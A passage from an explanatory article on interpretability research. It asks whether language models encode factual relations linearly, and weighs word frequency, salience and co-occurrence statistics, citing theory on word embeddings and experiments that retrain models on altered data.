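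The two correlations also differ in type. The 0.82 is an ordinary linear correlation, while the 0.46 is a rank correlation, which uses only how the relations rank by count and by score. Suppose five relations have log counts of 1, 4, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, and scores of 0.10, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. Their linear correlation is 0.99, because the rare relation scores far below the rest. Their rank correlation is zero, because the scores of the four common relations fall as their counts rise. Causality levels off near 1 for common relations, so a rank correlation would depend partly on small differences among relations that all score high.

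The relations also differ. The newer set includes links from first names to gender, religion and birthplace, which fall outside the earlier factual set. It also includes the landmark-to-continent relation, which Merullo and colleagues dropped. The switch from sequence counts to document counts probably matters little, because the two nearly agree.

Because all of these changed at once, the drop from 0.82 to 0.46 doesn't show that frequency matters less in newer models. Testing that would require computing both metrics and both correlations on the same relations and models.

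### How the entity lens works

The entity lens estimates what a model associates with a subject before the prompt mentions any relation. Take Russia as the subject. Rohweder and colleagues put eight other countries into the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For each one they take the Jacobian, J, from the country's hidden state at layer 17 to the final state at the end of the prompt. They then multiply each Jacobian by the difference between Russia's hidden state, s, and that of the reference country, and average the results:

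lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Converting this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary gives a ranked list. The subtraction is meant to remove associations Russia shares with Spain or Italy, such as "Europe", and leave ones like "vodka" and "Kremlin".

The researchers then ask the model a question, such as what a country's capital is, and look up the rank of the model's answer in the lens's list. A relation's score depends on the median rank across its subjects. The answer typically ranked around seventh for capitals and around 32,000th for chief executives. The lens uses the same prompt and layer for every relation, so it can't adapt to the question.

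The subtraction can lower the correct answer's rank if the reference subjects share that answer. For 61 French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight reference subjects spoke French, and 665 when they all did. A second version of the lens avoids this problem by leaving out the subtraction. Its correlation with faithfulness was 0.77.

### Does the subject already evoke the answer?

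Rohweder and colleagues favour an explanation based on salience, meaning how readily a subject evokes an answer. If the hidden state for France already contains a strong association with Paris, one matrix may be enough to extract it. But the model may need the relation and several non-linear steps to retrieve the name of a company's chief executive if the company's hidden state encodes it only weakly.

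To check that the lens measures salience, the researchers let the model write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the correct object. It mentioned the correct country for 96 percent of cities, but the correct father for only 11 percent of people. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the object in its top five. The published tables also imply a rank correlation of about 0.70 between this rate and faithfulness, although the researchers don't report it.

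They also split each linear map into a constant and a term that depends on the subject. In the test on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they replaced the capital map's subject term with the one from the largest-city map. The altered map still gave 12 correct capitals, as many as the original, while the constant alone gave none. This suggests that the constant determines the kind of answer and that the subject term contains information useful for several relations.

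Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several of these mismatched pairs scored above 0.7. For instance, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait worked on one another's subjects. The maps seem to extract broad properties such as gender or country rather than specific relations.

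Results within individual relations give reason for caution about salience, however. If salience explains why some relations are linear, it should also help explain why a linear map works for some subjects in a relation and not others. But the median correlation between the lens and the linear map within a relation was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues partly attribute this to ambiguous names like Barry Sobel's.

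The lens was also less successful in other models. Its correlation with faithfulness was 0.43 in GPT-J, where a simpler method that converts the subject's hidden state directly into tokens reached 0.47. In Qwen3 8B Base, the original prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. Adding a line break before the subject raised this to 0.66, and other wordings gave values from 0.24 to 0.73. The researchers tried these variations after seeing the low result, so the higher figures are less convincing than a result from a prompt fixed in advance.

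### Few answers, common answers and first tokens

A linear map's task is easier when many subjects share an answer. In the landmark-to-continent relation, each continent is the answer for 189 landmarks on average, whereas almost every company has a different chief executive. The number of subjects per answer correlated with faithfulness at 0.36, and it helps to explain the lens's largest errors. The map from first names to gender was 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicted, since a map only has to separate two answers, even though names aren't "known for" their gender. The map from people to their fathers was 38 points less faithful than predicted.

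The object's frequency may partly reflect the same thing. Common objects are often countries, languages or sports, which are answers for many subjects, while rare objects are often people's names. Rohweder and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to produce each answer's first token after short generic phrases. This probability had almost no correlation with faithfulness (−0.11). But it covers only one token and doesn't measure how often the full name appears in the data, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of object frequency.

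Scoring only the first token also distorts some results. OLMo 3 7B's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. A map that produced "University" for everyone would have a faithfulness of 0.59, the score Rohweder and colleagues measured. Without the correction to the two relations whose answers are years, the correlation between the lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

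A low score can also come from treating several relations as one. Lu and colleagues found that the product-to-maker relation mixes cars with software, and that separate maps for the two groups fitted better. But the separate maps improved cosine similarity by at most 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1, so mixing explains little in this case.

### Which explanations have researchers tested together?

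Rohweder and colleagues checked whether the lens still predicted faithfulness after accounting for some of the other explanations, but did not include the corpus counts in these checks.

| Predictor | Correlation with faithfulness | Lens's correlation after controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity lens | 0.74 | – |
| Object count | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Joint count | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Subjects per answer | 0.36 | 0.76 |
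| Subject count | 0.14 | Not reported |
| Model's prior for the answer's first token | −0.11 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column gives partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities would be related if a third did not vary. For x and y, controlling for z, the formula is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

After controlling for the number of subjects per answer, the correlation between lens score and faithfulness rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. The lens score's correlation with the number of subjects is only 0.09, so controlling for that number does little to weaken the link.

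The same calculation for the joint count requires its correlation with the lens score, which the paper does not report. The joint count's partial correlation with faithfulness would be 0.37 if that correlation were 0.3, and zero if it were 0.62.

Even a result of zero would not show that frequency is irrelevant, because frequency could make an answer salient. If writers often mention Paris when they write about France, a model may learn to associate the two strongly. One corpus measure fits this idea. Among documents that mention a relation's subjects, the share that also mention the matching object correlated with faithfulness at 0.55, somewhat higher than the joint count did. However, this share also tends to be higher for common objects, so it does not separate salience from object frequency.

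In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) controlled for subject frequency and the number of answers together, but they were predicting how well a model generalizes after further training, not how linear a relation is.

### Rarer countries

Comparing facts within a single relation avoids several of these problems, because the question and the kind of answer stay the same. The test on capitals covered 22 countries, nine from the original dataset and 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which they describe as rarer in text. The model named all 22 capitals correctly, but the linear map reproduced seven of the nine original capitals and only five of the 13 added ones. The results for largest cities were the same.

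We would expect this if linear structure weakens for rare subjects, even when the model gets the fact right. But the groups are small, and by a standard test, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the map worked equally well for both. The researchers also don't report counts for the individual countries. Rarer countries may also evoke their capitals less strongly, so the comparison supports a role for frequency but doesn't separate it from salience.

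### Other models, layers and wordings

Linearity also depends on the model and on how researchers test for it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B about the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of thousands of sentences. They then trained linear probes to predict each model's answer probabilities from its hidden state for the sentence without the question.

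At the middle layer, the probe matched both models' answers well for tense and truth. For language, its F1 score (1 means perfect agreement) was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. For subjectivity, it was 0.88 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, the latter no better than a probe trained on shuffled hidden states. Language and tense were already readable in early layers, while truth and subjectivity became most readable in Llama's middle layers. Wording mattered more in Gemma. For example, asking about a sentence's language in Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's score by an average of 12.5 points.

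Valer and colleagues also found that LREs missed linear structure that their probe detected. The LRE came close to the probe only for truth. It also needed a different prompt, which may have contributed to its poor results elsewhere. A low LRE score for a rare relation could therefore mean that the method missed linear structure that was there. The study did not measure frequency, so it can't show whether this happens more often for rare concepts.

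Given these differences, it is unclear whether linearity comes from what a model has learned or from how its weights encode that knowledge. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for every next token, either both represent a relation linearly or neither does.

The simplest case shows why. Let f(t) be the first model's final hidden state after a text t, and g(t) the second model's. If the two models have the same number of dimensions and their vectors span all of them, identical probabilities imply that f(t) = Mg(t) for some invertible matrix M. Now suppose that the first model is linear for a question q, so that adding q to any text s gives f(s, q) = Af(s) + a. Substituting Mg for f and multiplying by the inverse of M gives

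g(s, q) = (M⁻¹AM)g(s) + M⁻¹a.

This is a matrix times the old state plus a constant, so the second model is linear too. The full theorem also covers models of different sizes, as long as the linear structure lies in the part of the hidden state that affects the output.

Real models never have exactly the same probabilities, and the proof covers only final-layer states, whereas LREs start from a middle layer. Llama and Gemma can differ without contradicting the theorem because they make different predictions. Still, if the result holds approximately, linearity depends on the probabilities that a model learns from its training text. The text is therefore a sensible place to look for a cause, although the theorem does not show that frequency in particular is the cause.

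## Why would repetition in text produce linear structure?

Word embeddings are the simplest models in which to look for an answer. They have no layers and give each word the same vector in every sentence. The best-known program for making them, word2vec, learns only from which words appear near each other. In 2013, its developers reported that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the closest vector among all the other words is "queen". This is a very simple linear relation, since adding one constant vector turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman" without a matrix.

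### What word2vec learns

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

Suppose a text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Snow" is the first word in 1,000 of them and "Canada" is the second word in 2,000. If the two words were unrelated, we would expect about two "snow Canada" pairs. If there are 40, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 20, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

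*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that the most popular version of word2vec learns this number without ever calculating it. That version gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour, or context, of other words. For every real pair of word and context in the text, the program makes k fake pairs by drawing context words at random. It adjusts the vectors so that the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

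Take one pair of words that appears n times in the text and would appear m times by chance. The program meets it n times as a real pair and about km times as a fake one. If the dot product is x, the program gives the pair a probability of σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of being real, so training tries to maximize

n log σ(x) + km log σ(−x).

The slope of this expression is nσ(−x) − kmσ(x), which is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = n/(km). The left side equals eˣ, so the best dot product is

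x = log(n/m) − log k = PMI − log k.

Training therefore adjusts two sets of vectors so that their dot products reproduce a huge table of PMI values, each shifted by the same constant. Mathematicians call this factorizing the table.

The derivation assumes that the program can set each dot product without affecting the others, which would take a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings on Wikipedia for a vocabulary of about 190,000 words. With one fake pair per real pair, the embeddings fell short of the best possible score by 31 percent at 100 dimensions and by 7 percent at 1,000.

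### When does an analogy hold?

The factorization tells us what must be true of a text for king − man + woman to equal queen. We can rewrite the analogy as king − queen = man − woman and take the dot product of both sides with the context vector of some other word, c. The left side becomes PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c), because the constant log k cancels. The overall probability of c cancels too, which leaves the logarithm of P(c | king)/P(c | queen). The same steps on the right side give the condition

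P(c | king)/P(c | queen) = P(c | man)/P(c | woman)

for every word c. If "beard" is five times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", it must also be five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, provided that the factorization is exact and the context vectors span the whole space.

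They also proved a version about the pairs themselves. For an analogy to hold across a set of pairs, PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) must be the same for every pair, and two geometric conditions must also hold. This proof needs further assumptions, including that every word appears near itself at the same rate. In a test on 14 sets of analogies, vector arithmetic was less accurate for sets in which this sum varied more between pairs (correlation −0.70).

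*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives analogies from PMI by a different argument, but that argument also holds only if the linear relations survive when training compresses a table with one column per word into a few hundred dimensions.

### The theory is about ratios

None of these conditions requires words to be common. Duplicating the whole text doubles every count but leaves every probability and PMI the same. Four words that each appear 50 times can satisfy the condition on ratios just as well as four that each appear 50,000 times. The second theorem does include the joint probability of each pair, but it needs that probability to be equal across pairs rather than high.

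Taken literally, the theory predicts that repetition has no effect on linear structure. But it assumes exact probabilities, training that runs to completion and unlimited dimensions. Real models meet none of these assumptions, and the failure of any one could let repetition affect linear structure.

**Sampling noise.** A model learns from a finite amount of text, so the observed ratio for a rare word may be far from its true value. If two words appear *a* and *b* times near *c*, and the occurrences are independent, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b). The table shows the effect for a true ratio of 2, whose logarithm is 0.69.

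| Counts observed | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.22 | 0.2 to 22 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.39 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 200 and 100 | 0.12 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

With counts of 2 and 1, the error is nearly twice as large as the quantity we want to measure, so we can hardly tell from the text which word is more likely to appear near c. With counts of 2,000 and 1,000, the ratio is almost exact. An analogy compares two such ratios, so it depends on four counts, and the smallest contributes most of the error. Duplicate documents make the true error larger than the formula gives, because they add no independent evidence.

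**Incomplete training.** The slope nσ(−x) − kmσ(x) is proportional to the counts. Dot products start near zero and each training pair moves them a little, so the dot product for a pair that occurs twice may still be far from its best value when training stops.

**Limited capacity.** An embedding with too few dimensions must get some dot products wrong. The counts multiply each pair's term in the objective, so an error on one pair changes the objective 100 times as much as the same error on a pair with the same PMI but a hundredth of the counts. Levy and Goldberg note that the best compromise is therefore more accurate for frequent pairs.

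If a concept is rare, training on the same text again would help with incomplete training but not with noise, and extra dimensions would help with limited capacity. Noise and incomplete training both depend on the number of mentions rather than their share of the text, which fits the finding that the thresholds for GPT-J and OLMo-7B were closer as counts than as rates. Limited capacity could explain why the smaller OLMo model needed more mentions than the larger one. None of the three produces a sharp threshold. Sampling error, for instance, shrinks with the square root of the count, so a hundred times as many mentions makes it ten times smaller. A score such as causality could still rise steeply, because an edit succeeds as soon as the intended answer becomes more likely than the alternatives.

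As expected, word embeddings tend to solve analogies more accurately when the paired words appear together more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that vector arithmetic solved 95.4 percent of analogies between common countries and their capitals, which appeared together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia. It solved only 9.2 percent of those between countries and currencies, which had a median of 19. Across all 14 sets, their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.71 between median count and accuracy. Some sets are clear exceptions. Adjectives and their comparatives had a median count of only 194.5 but an accuracy of 87 percent, higher than the 74 percent for cities and their states, which had a median of 4,483.

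The researchers also measured the gap between each dot product and its target value, and found that it varied less for frequent pairs. This gap can't come from sampling noise, because they calculated the target from the same text that the model was trained on. It must come from incomplete training or limited capacity. Sampling noise adds to this error, because the target itself is unreliable for a rare pair.

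### From word vectors to next-token prediction

A similar argument about ratios applies to language models. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) assume that hidden concepts, such as whether a person is male or female, determine which tokens follow which contexts. They attribute linear structure to the training objective and to a tendency of gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights.

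The training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the text. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state, h, and that token's vector, u, so the log-odds of "her" over "his" are h · (u_her − u_his).

Suppose that changing a sentence's subject from a man to a woman raises these log-odds by the same amount whether the sentence is about royalty or farming. For the model to match the text, the change in its hidden state must have the same dot product with u_her − u_his in both cases. If this holds for enough pairs of tokens, the change must be the same vector in both cases, which gives the model a single direction for gender. As with word embeddings, the argument depends on the odds and not on how many sentences are about royalty.

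The tendency of gradient descent matters when some tokens never follow a context, because their log-odds are infinite and no finite weights can match them. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarizes theoretical results showing that, in simplified models, the weights then keep growing along a direction that separates the tokens that can follow from those that can't. If training can also freely adjust the context vectors, the part of the scores that depends only on which tokens can follow comes to dominate. In that limit, a token that follows a context once in a thousand times is grouped with one that follows it half the time. Theories of very long training therefore give frequency an even smaller role than the ratio argument does.

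They also describe the final layer, where the model turns hidden states into scores. Experiments usually find stronger linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's open problems.

### Which concepts get a direction?

Limited capacity is a serious constraint for language models, which have a few thousand dimensions and far more concepts to represent. The leading explanation of how they cope is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

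f(x) = Az(x),

where f(x) is the hidden state for an input x, each column of A is the direction of one feature, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. The number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions, but only a few entries of z(x) are above zero for any one input.

This works because a space with many dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. Reading one feature by its direction therefore picks up a little interference from every other feature present. With 100 other features of equal strength, the total interference is typically about 0.16 times the feature's own signal, which is small enough to tolerate.

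The paper also proves that if a dictionary of features can describe every input exactly with at most K of them, a dictionary with one feature fewer that still describes every input must use twice as many features for at least one input. This is a worst-case result, but a model minimizes its average error, and an input that almost never occurs adds very little to that average. The equation doesn't determine which concepts should have their own direction.

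*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) finds that when a model has to pass information through a bottleneck with few dimensions, cross-entropy favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token. In the simplest case, a direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. With invented numbers, a concept that is relevant to one token in 100 and improves the prediction by 0.5 units would have a priority of 0.005. A concept that is relevant to one token in 10,000 and improves the prediction by 5 units would have a priority of only 0.0005, so it would be left out if there was room for only one of them. If it improved the prediction by 100 units instead, it would have the higher priority.

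This is the most direct theoretical reason to expect frequency to matter, but it also implies that frequency alone is not enough. The law rests on strong assumptions. The list of possible directions must be fixed in advance, and the simple product applies only when the directions are perpendicular. When they are not, the theory uses a rescaling that removes correlations between directions, then selects a whole subspace and no longer ranks individual named concepts. In synthetic tasks, trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models), and pretrained language models, the directions selected by the theory were the easiest to read linearly. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective for steering.

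### How linear structure develops during training

Jiang and colleagues proved that concept directions become perfectly parallel in the limit of infinite training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, point out that networks seldom reach that state and calculate what happens during training in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

Their network learns about red and blue squares and circles. They subtract the average hidden state for red circles from that for red squares, do the same for the blue shapes, and take the cosine similarity of the two differences. A value of 1 means that the network represents shape along the same direction for both colours. A linear probe trained only on red shapes is then most likely to work on blue ones.

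At the end of training, this alignment is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x compares the input signal specific to combinations of shape and colour with the input signal for shape itself. ν_y does the same for the outputs the network learns to produce. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.16, the alignment is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either ν_x or ν_y is zero, the alignment is 1.

A network that starts with very small weights can become almost perfectly aligned and stay that way for a long time before its alignment settles at a lower final value. The time the network takes to learn the shape direction is inversely proportional to the product of the shape signal's strength in the inputs and its strength in the outputs.

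The solution assumes a network without non-linear steps, although Yang and colleagues extend parts of it to some non-linear networks. It also assumes that the final layer is always optimal, that the data have a particular symmetry, and that all four classes have the same number of examples. Because of the last assumption, the theory doesn't cover differences in frequency. If rarity weakens a concept's signal, we might expect a rare concept to become linear later in training than a common one, but it wouldn't necessarily end up less linear. Limited capacity would leave it less linear even after training.

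According to *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025), concepts in real language models become easier to separate linearly during training, and even closely related ones, such as anger and sadness, become steerable at different stages.

### Structure that many words share

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that a concept's linear structure can depend more on the rest of the vocabulary than on the concept's own words. All of the explanations above assume that it depends mainly on the concept's own words.

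They describe each word by a list of attributes with two possible values, such as male or female and royal or not royal, written as +1 and −1. Each attribute independently makes words more likely to appear near others that share it. Independent effects multiply probabilities, so they add up in the logarithm. If both values of every attribute are equally common, the PMI of words i and j is, apart from a constant,

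γ₁a_i1 a_j1 + γ₂a_i2 a_j2 + …,

where a_i1 is word i's value for the first attribute and γ₁ is the strength of that attribute's effect. This is the dot product of two vectors that have one coordinate for each attribute. Changing a word from male to female moves its vector by the same amount in the same direction, whichever word it is, so every gender analogy holds exactly.

Korchinski and colleagues' model also explains a 2020 finding by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues that analogies survive even if you delete every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". In the model, the gender signal is spread across the whole PMI table, since "king" also appears more often than "queen" near "beard", "his" and thousands of other words. With 12 attributes, there are 4,096 possible words. The gender signal grows in proportion to that number, but the disturbance from deleting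 the pairs grows only with its square root, 64. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the matching pairs from a table based on Wikipedia, analogy accuracy barely fell.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) extends the idea to concepts that vary continuously, such as the time of year. It reports that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. April and May, for example, appear together about as often, relative to chance, as October and November. Because of this symmetry, the strongest patterns in a table of these values for every pair of months are a sine wave and a cosine wave with a period of one year. Using the two waves as coordinates places the months around a circle in calendar order.

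Historical years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts that they lie along an open curve, from which a linear probe can read the date. Both shapes appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. Heavy coverage of particular years can distort the geometry. The curve for years has small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

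The researchers then tested how much the circle depends on the months appearing together. They took a PMI table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. The dot products between months even came close to the values that the researchers had erased. (They left out "May" when they looked for the circle, because the word has another common meaning.)

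Other seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A table of just the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, again without month-month counts. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order.

### A rare concept among common relatives

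These experiments suggest that a word can fit into a linear structure without appearing many times near the words most closely related to it. For example, a rare word for a winter festival might appear twice near each of 100 winter words and once near each of 100 summer words. Comparing its counts for any one winter word and any one summer word gives a standard error of 1.2, as in the noise table, so the comparison is almost useless. But if the seasonal direction already exists, all 200 words provide evidence about the festival word's position along it. Their combined counts are 200 and 100, which reduces the standard error to 0.12.

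A rare concept does not benefit in this way if few common words vary with it. Relations may also differ in how many common words vary with them. Many words besides "France" distinguish Paris from Tokyo, such as the names of languages, rivers and neighbouring countries. The words near an obscure chief executive's name might indicate the industry but not the company.

If this is right, a joint count is partly a proxy for how much two words' neighbours overlap. France and Paris often appear together, but they also share many neighbours, which would keep them linked even if every joint mention disappeared. The correlation between joint counts and causality scores can't separate the effect of joint mentions from that of shared neighbours. Karkada and colleagues' experiments also don't settle how rare a word can be and still fit the linear structure. They erased only the counts of months appearing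 with other months, so each month remained a frequent word with many other neighbours.

For concepts arranged in a hierarchy, the theory is more specific about what a rare concept might lose. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database of category relations (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal), and finds that the PMI of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. From this, the paper proves that in an idealized tree where every category splits into two, the strongest patterns separate broad groups and the weaker ones separate finer groups. In its example, plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, and finally daisies from poppies.

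The predicted patterns matched both word embeddings and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score tokens much better than chance. Because noise and limited capacity destroy weak patterns first, a model could have a clear linear representation of an obscure species as a bird but no linear representation of what distinguishes it from other birds. Nava and Wyart did not test this. They used only words that Gemma stores as a single token, which excludes most rare words. Karkada and colleagues similarly used only the 25,000 most common words.

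### How much of this applies to a transformer?

An embedding gives "Paris" the same vector in every sentence, but a transformer uses attention to adjust its hidden state to the context. Attention determines how much information each token takes from each earlier one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) tested how much this flexibility matters by replacing a model's attention with its average over a large body of text. Under this replacement, the attention from "Paris" to "France" is always the same, whatever the sentence is about.

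Early in training, the replacement did not affect how well three models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters predicted real text. A difference appeared around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt, and it kept growing. A transformer early in training is therefore much closer to a word embedding than a fully trained one is. This may be why theories based on co-occurrence predict so much of its geometry.

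In fully trained models from GPT-2 to Qwen3 14B, average attention still predicted each token's average hidden state across layers. Predictions based on co-occurrence were less accurate, even though co-occurrence and average attention are strongly correlated. An LRE starts from a hidden state that already reflects the subject's context, such as the state for "Davis" after "Miles". No theory based on fixed word vectors describes how that state forms.

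## Does changing the training data change how a concept is represented?

Facts whose two names often appear together in the training data differ from rarer facts in other ways. They appear in more varied sentences and tend to involve better-known names. People also write more about each name separately and about similar pairs of names. Any of these differences could help a model represent a fact linearly.

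To find out which of them matters, researchers can change the data and train the model again. Ideally, the new data would differ from the old in only one respect. This is hard to do with real text, because deleting every document that mentions both France and Paris also deletes much of what the model could have learned about the Louvre.

Changing the training data could also have several effects, each measured differently. The model might learn a fact it would otherwise get wrong, which can be tested by asking it questions. It might encode the fact more linearly, which can be tested with a probe or an LRE. Or it might become easier to steer, so that a small change to its hidden states alters the output as intended and does little other damage. One effect can occur without the others. Merullo and colleagues found with constellations that a model can answer most questions about a relation correctly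 even though edits based on an LRE often fail.

### Estimating causes without retraining

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate causal effects from models that were already trained, because retraining is expensive. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, mainly to find out whether these models tend to choose the object that appears most often with the subject, regardless of which relation the sentence is about.

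They began with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly affects. The graph identifies confounders, which influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. If X is the cause, Y the outcome and Z the confounders, the effect of setting X ourselves is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z).

We compare cases within each level of Z and then average over the levels. Suppose that half of all pairs appear together often and half rarely. Among the common pairs, a model picks the subject's top companion 50 percent of the time and the runner-up 30 percent. Among the rare pairs, it picks the top companion 20 percent of the time and the runner-up 10 percent. The gap is 20 points for common pairs and 10 for rare ones, so the adjusted effect of being the top companion is their average, 15 points. If 80 percent of top companions are common pairs and 80 percent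 of runners-up are rare ones, a comparison that ignores Z would give 44 percent against 14 percent. Half of that 30-point difference would come from the confounder.

The adjusted effect was 18.5 percentage points for the smaller of the two original BERT models. It averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, and it was close to zero in models with random weights. It ranged from almost nothing for people's occupations to 58 points for capitals. The effect was only 5.8 points in a version of RoBERTa, a related model, that the researchers trained on the same text. That version relied more on the object that most often completes a sentence pattern.

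These estimates are reliable only if the graph is correct. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct for unmeasured confounders. For example, their co-occurrence estimate doesn't adjust for how common an object is overall, so a model that favours common names could appear to follow co-occurrence. The method also measures only which word the model chooses, so it doesn't show how the model's hidden states encode the fact.

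### Removing and adding documents

The release of OLMo 2's checkpoints and data made a direct test practical, because researchers can return to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next and repeat only that part of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History*, early in the training of models with one and seven billion parameters. They chose facts that a model first got right at the end of a particular stretch of training, then replaced some of the documents in that stretch.

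Replacing documents that mentioned both the subject and the object lowered accuracy on these facts, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than the score for always giving each relation's most common answer. Replacing documents that mentioned either name prevented the model from learning the facts at all, although this affected 17 to 44 percent of documents, compared with less than 5 percent for joint mentions. In the opposite test, the researchers moved documents with joint mentions to an earlier stretch of training, and the model learned more of the facts early. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either test.

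Joint mentions therefore help a model learn facts, but they aren't the only text that matters. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from documents that mention only one of the names, which would fit the word-embedding experiments in which the months still formed a circle without any month-month counts. Some may come from joint mentions earlier in training, which the researchers didn't remove. Gottesman and colleagues found that a fact's frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and suggest that when the fact first appears may also play a part.

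Nadkarni and colleagues measured accuracy but not linearity. A natural next step would be to fit LREs to their altered checkpoints, although 150 or 500 training steps may be too few to change how a model represents a whole relation.

### Making rare names as common as famous ones

Frequency can also affect which strategy a model uses to answer a question. Larger countries tend to appear more often in OLMo 2's training data. For example, "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times, and the logarithms of area and frequency correlate at 0.62. A model asked which of two countries is larger can therefore do fairly well by choosing the more common name. This fails for France and Brazil, since France appears about three times as often but is much smaller.

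Chan and colleagues tested whether the uneven distribution causes this shortcut by training models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens. The data was mostly natural text, plus a small share of practice sentences that compared two countries and gave the right answer. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to predict the model's choices from which name had appeared more often so far, which name came first in the question, and which country was larger. If removing one of these factors made the predictions much worse, the model was probably relying on it.

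With enough practice sentences, the models first favoured the more common name, then favoured a position in the question, and finally learned to compare areas. When practice sentences made up 0.01 percent of the data or less, the models never learned to compare areas. At 1 percent, they skipped the stage of favouring a position. The early preference for common names was nearly the same whatever the share of practice sentences.

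It did depend on how often the names appeared. When the researchers selected natural text in which every country appeared about equally often, the preference became much weaker. When they also balanced the practice sentences, it nearly vanished, and the models learned the comparison soonest. (Chan and colleagues' conference abstract says that the preference "disappears", while the later full paper says that it weakens.)

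Balancing the names in natural text also changed what the text was about. The researchers give the example of dropping passages on United States politics and adding ones on tropical fruit in Madagascar. Balancing the practice sentences avoids this problem because only the names change. But balancing those sentences alone had a smaller effect than balancing the natural text. It left a strong early preference for common names, perhaps because the practice sentences made up so little of the data.

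Both changes were also measured only by the names the models chose, and a model might compare areas correctly either by reading each one from a single direction or by some less orderly method.

### When true statements appear with other true statements

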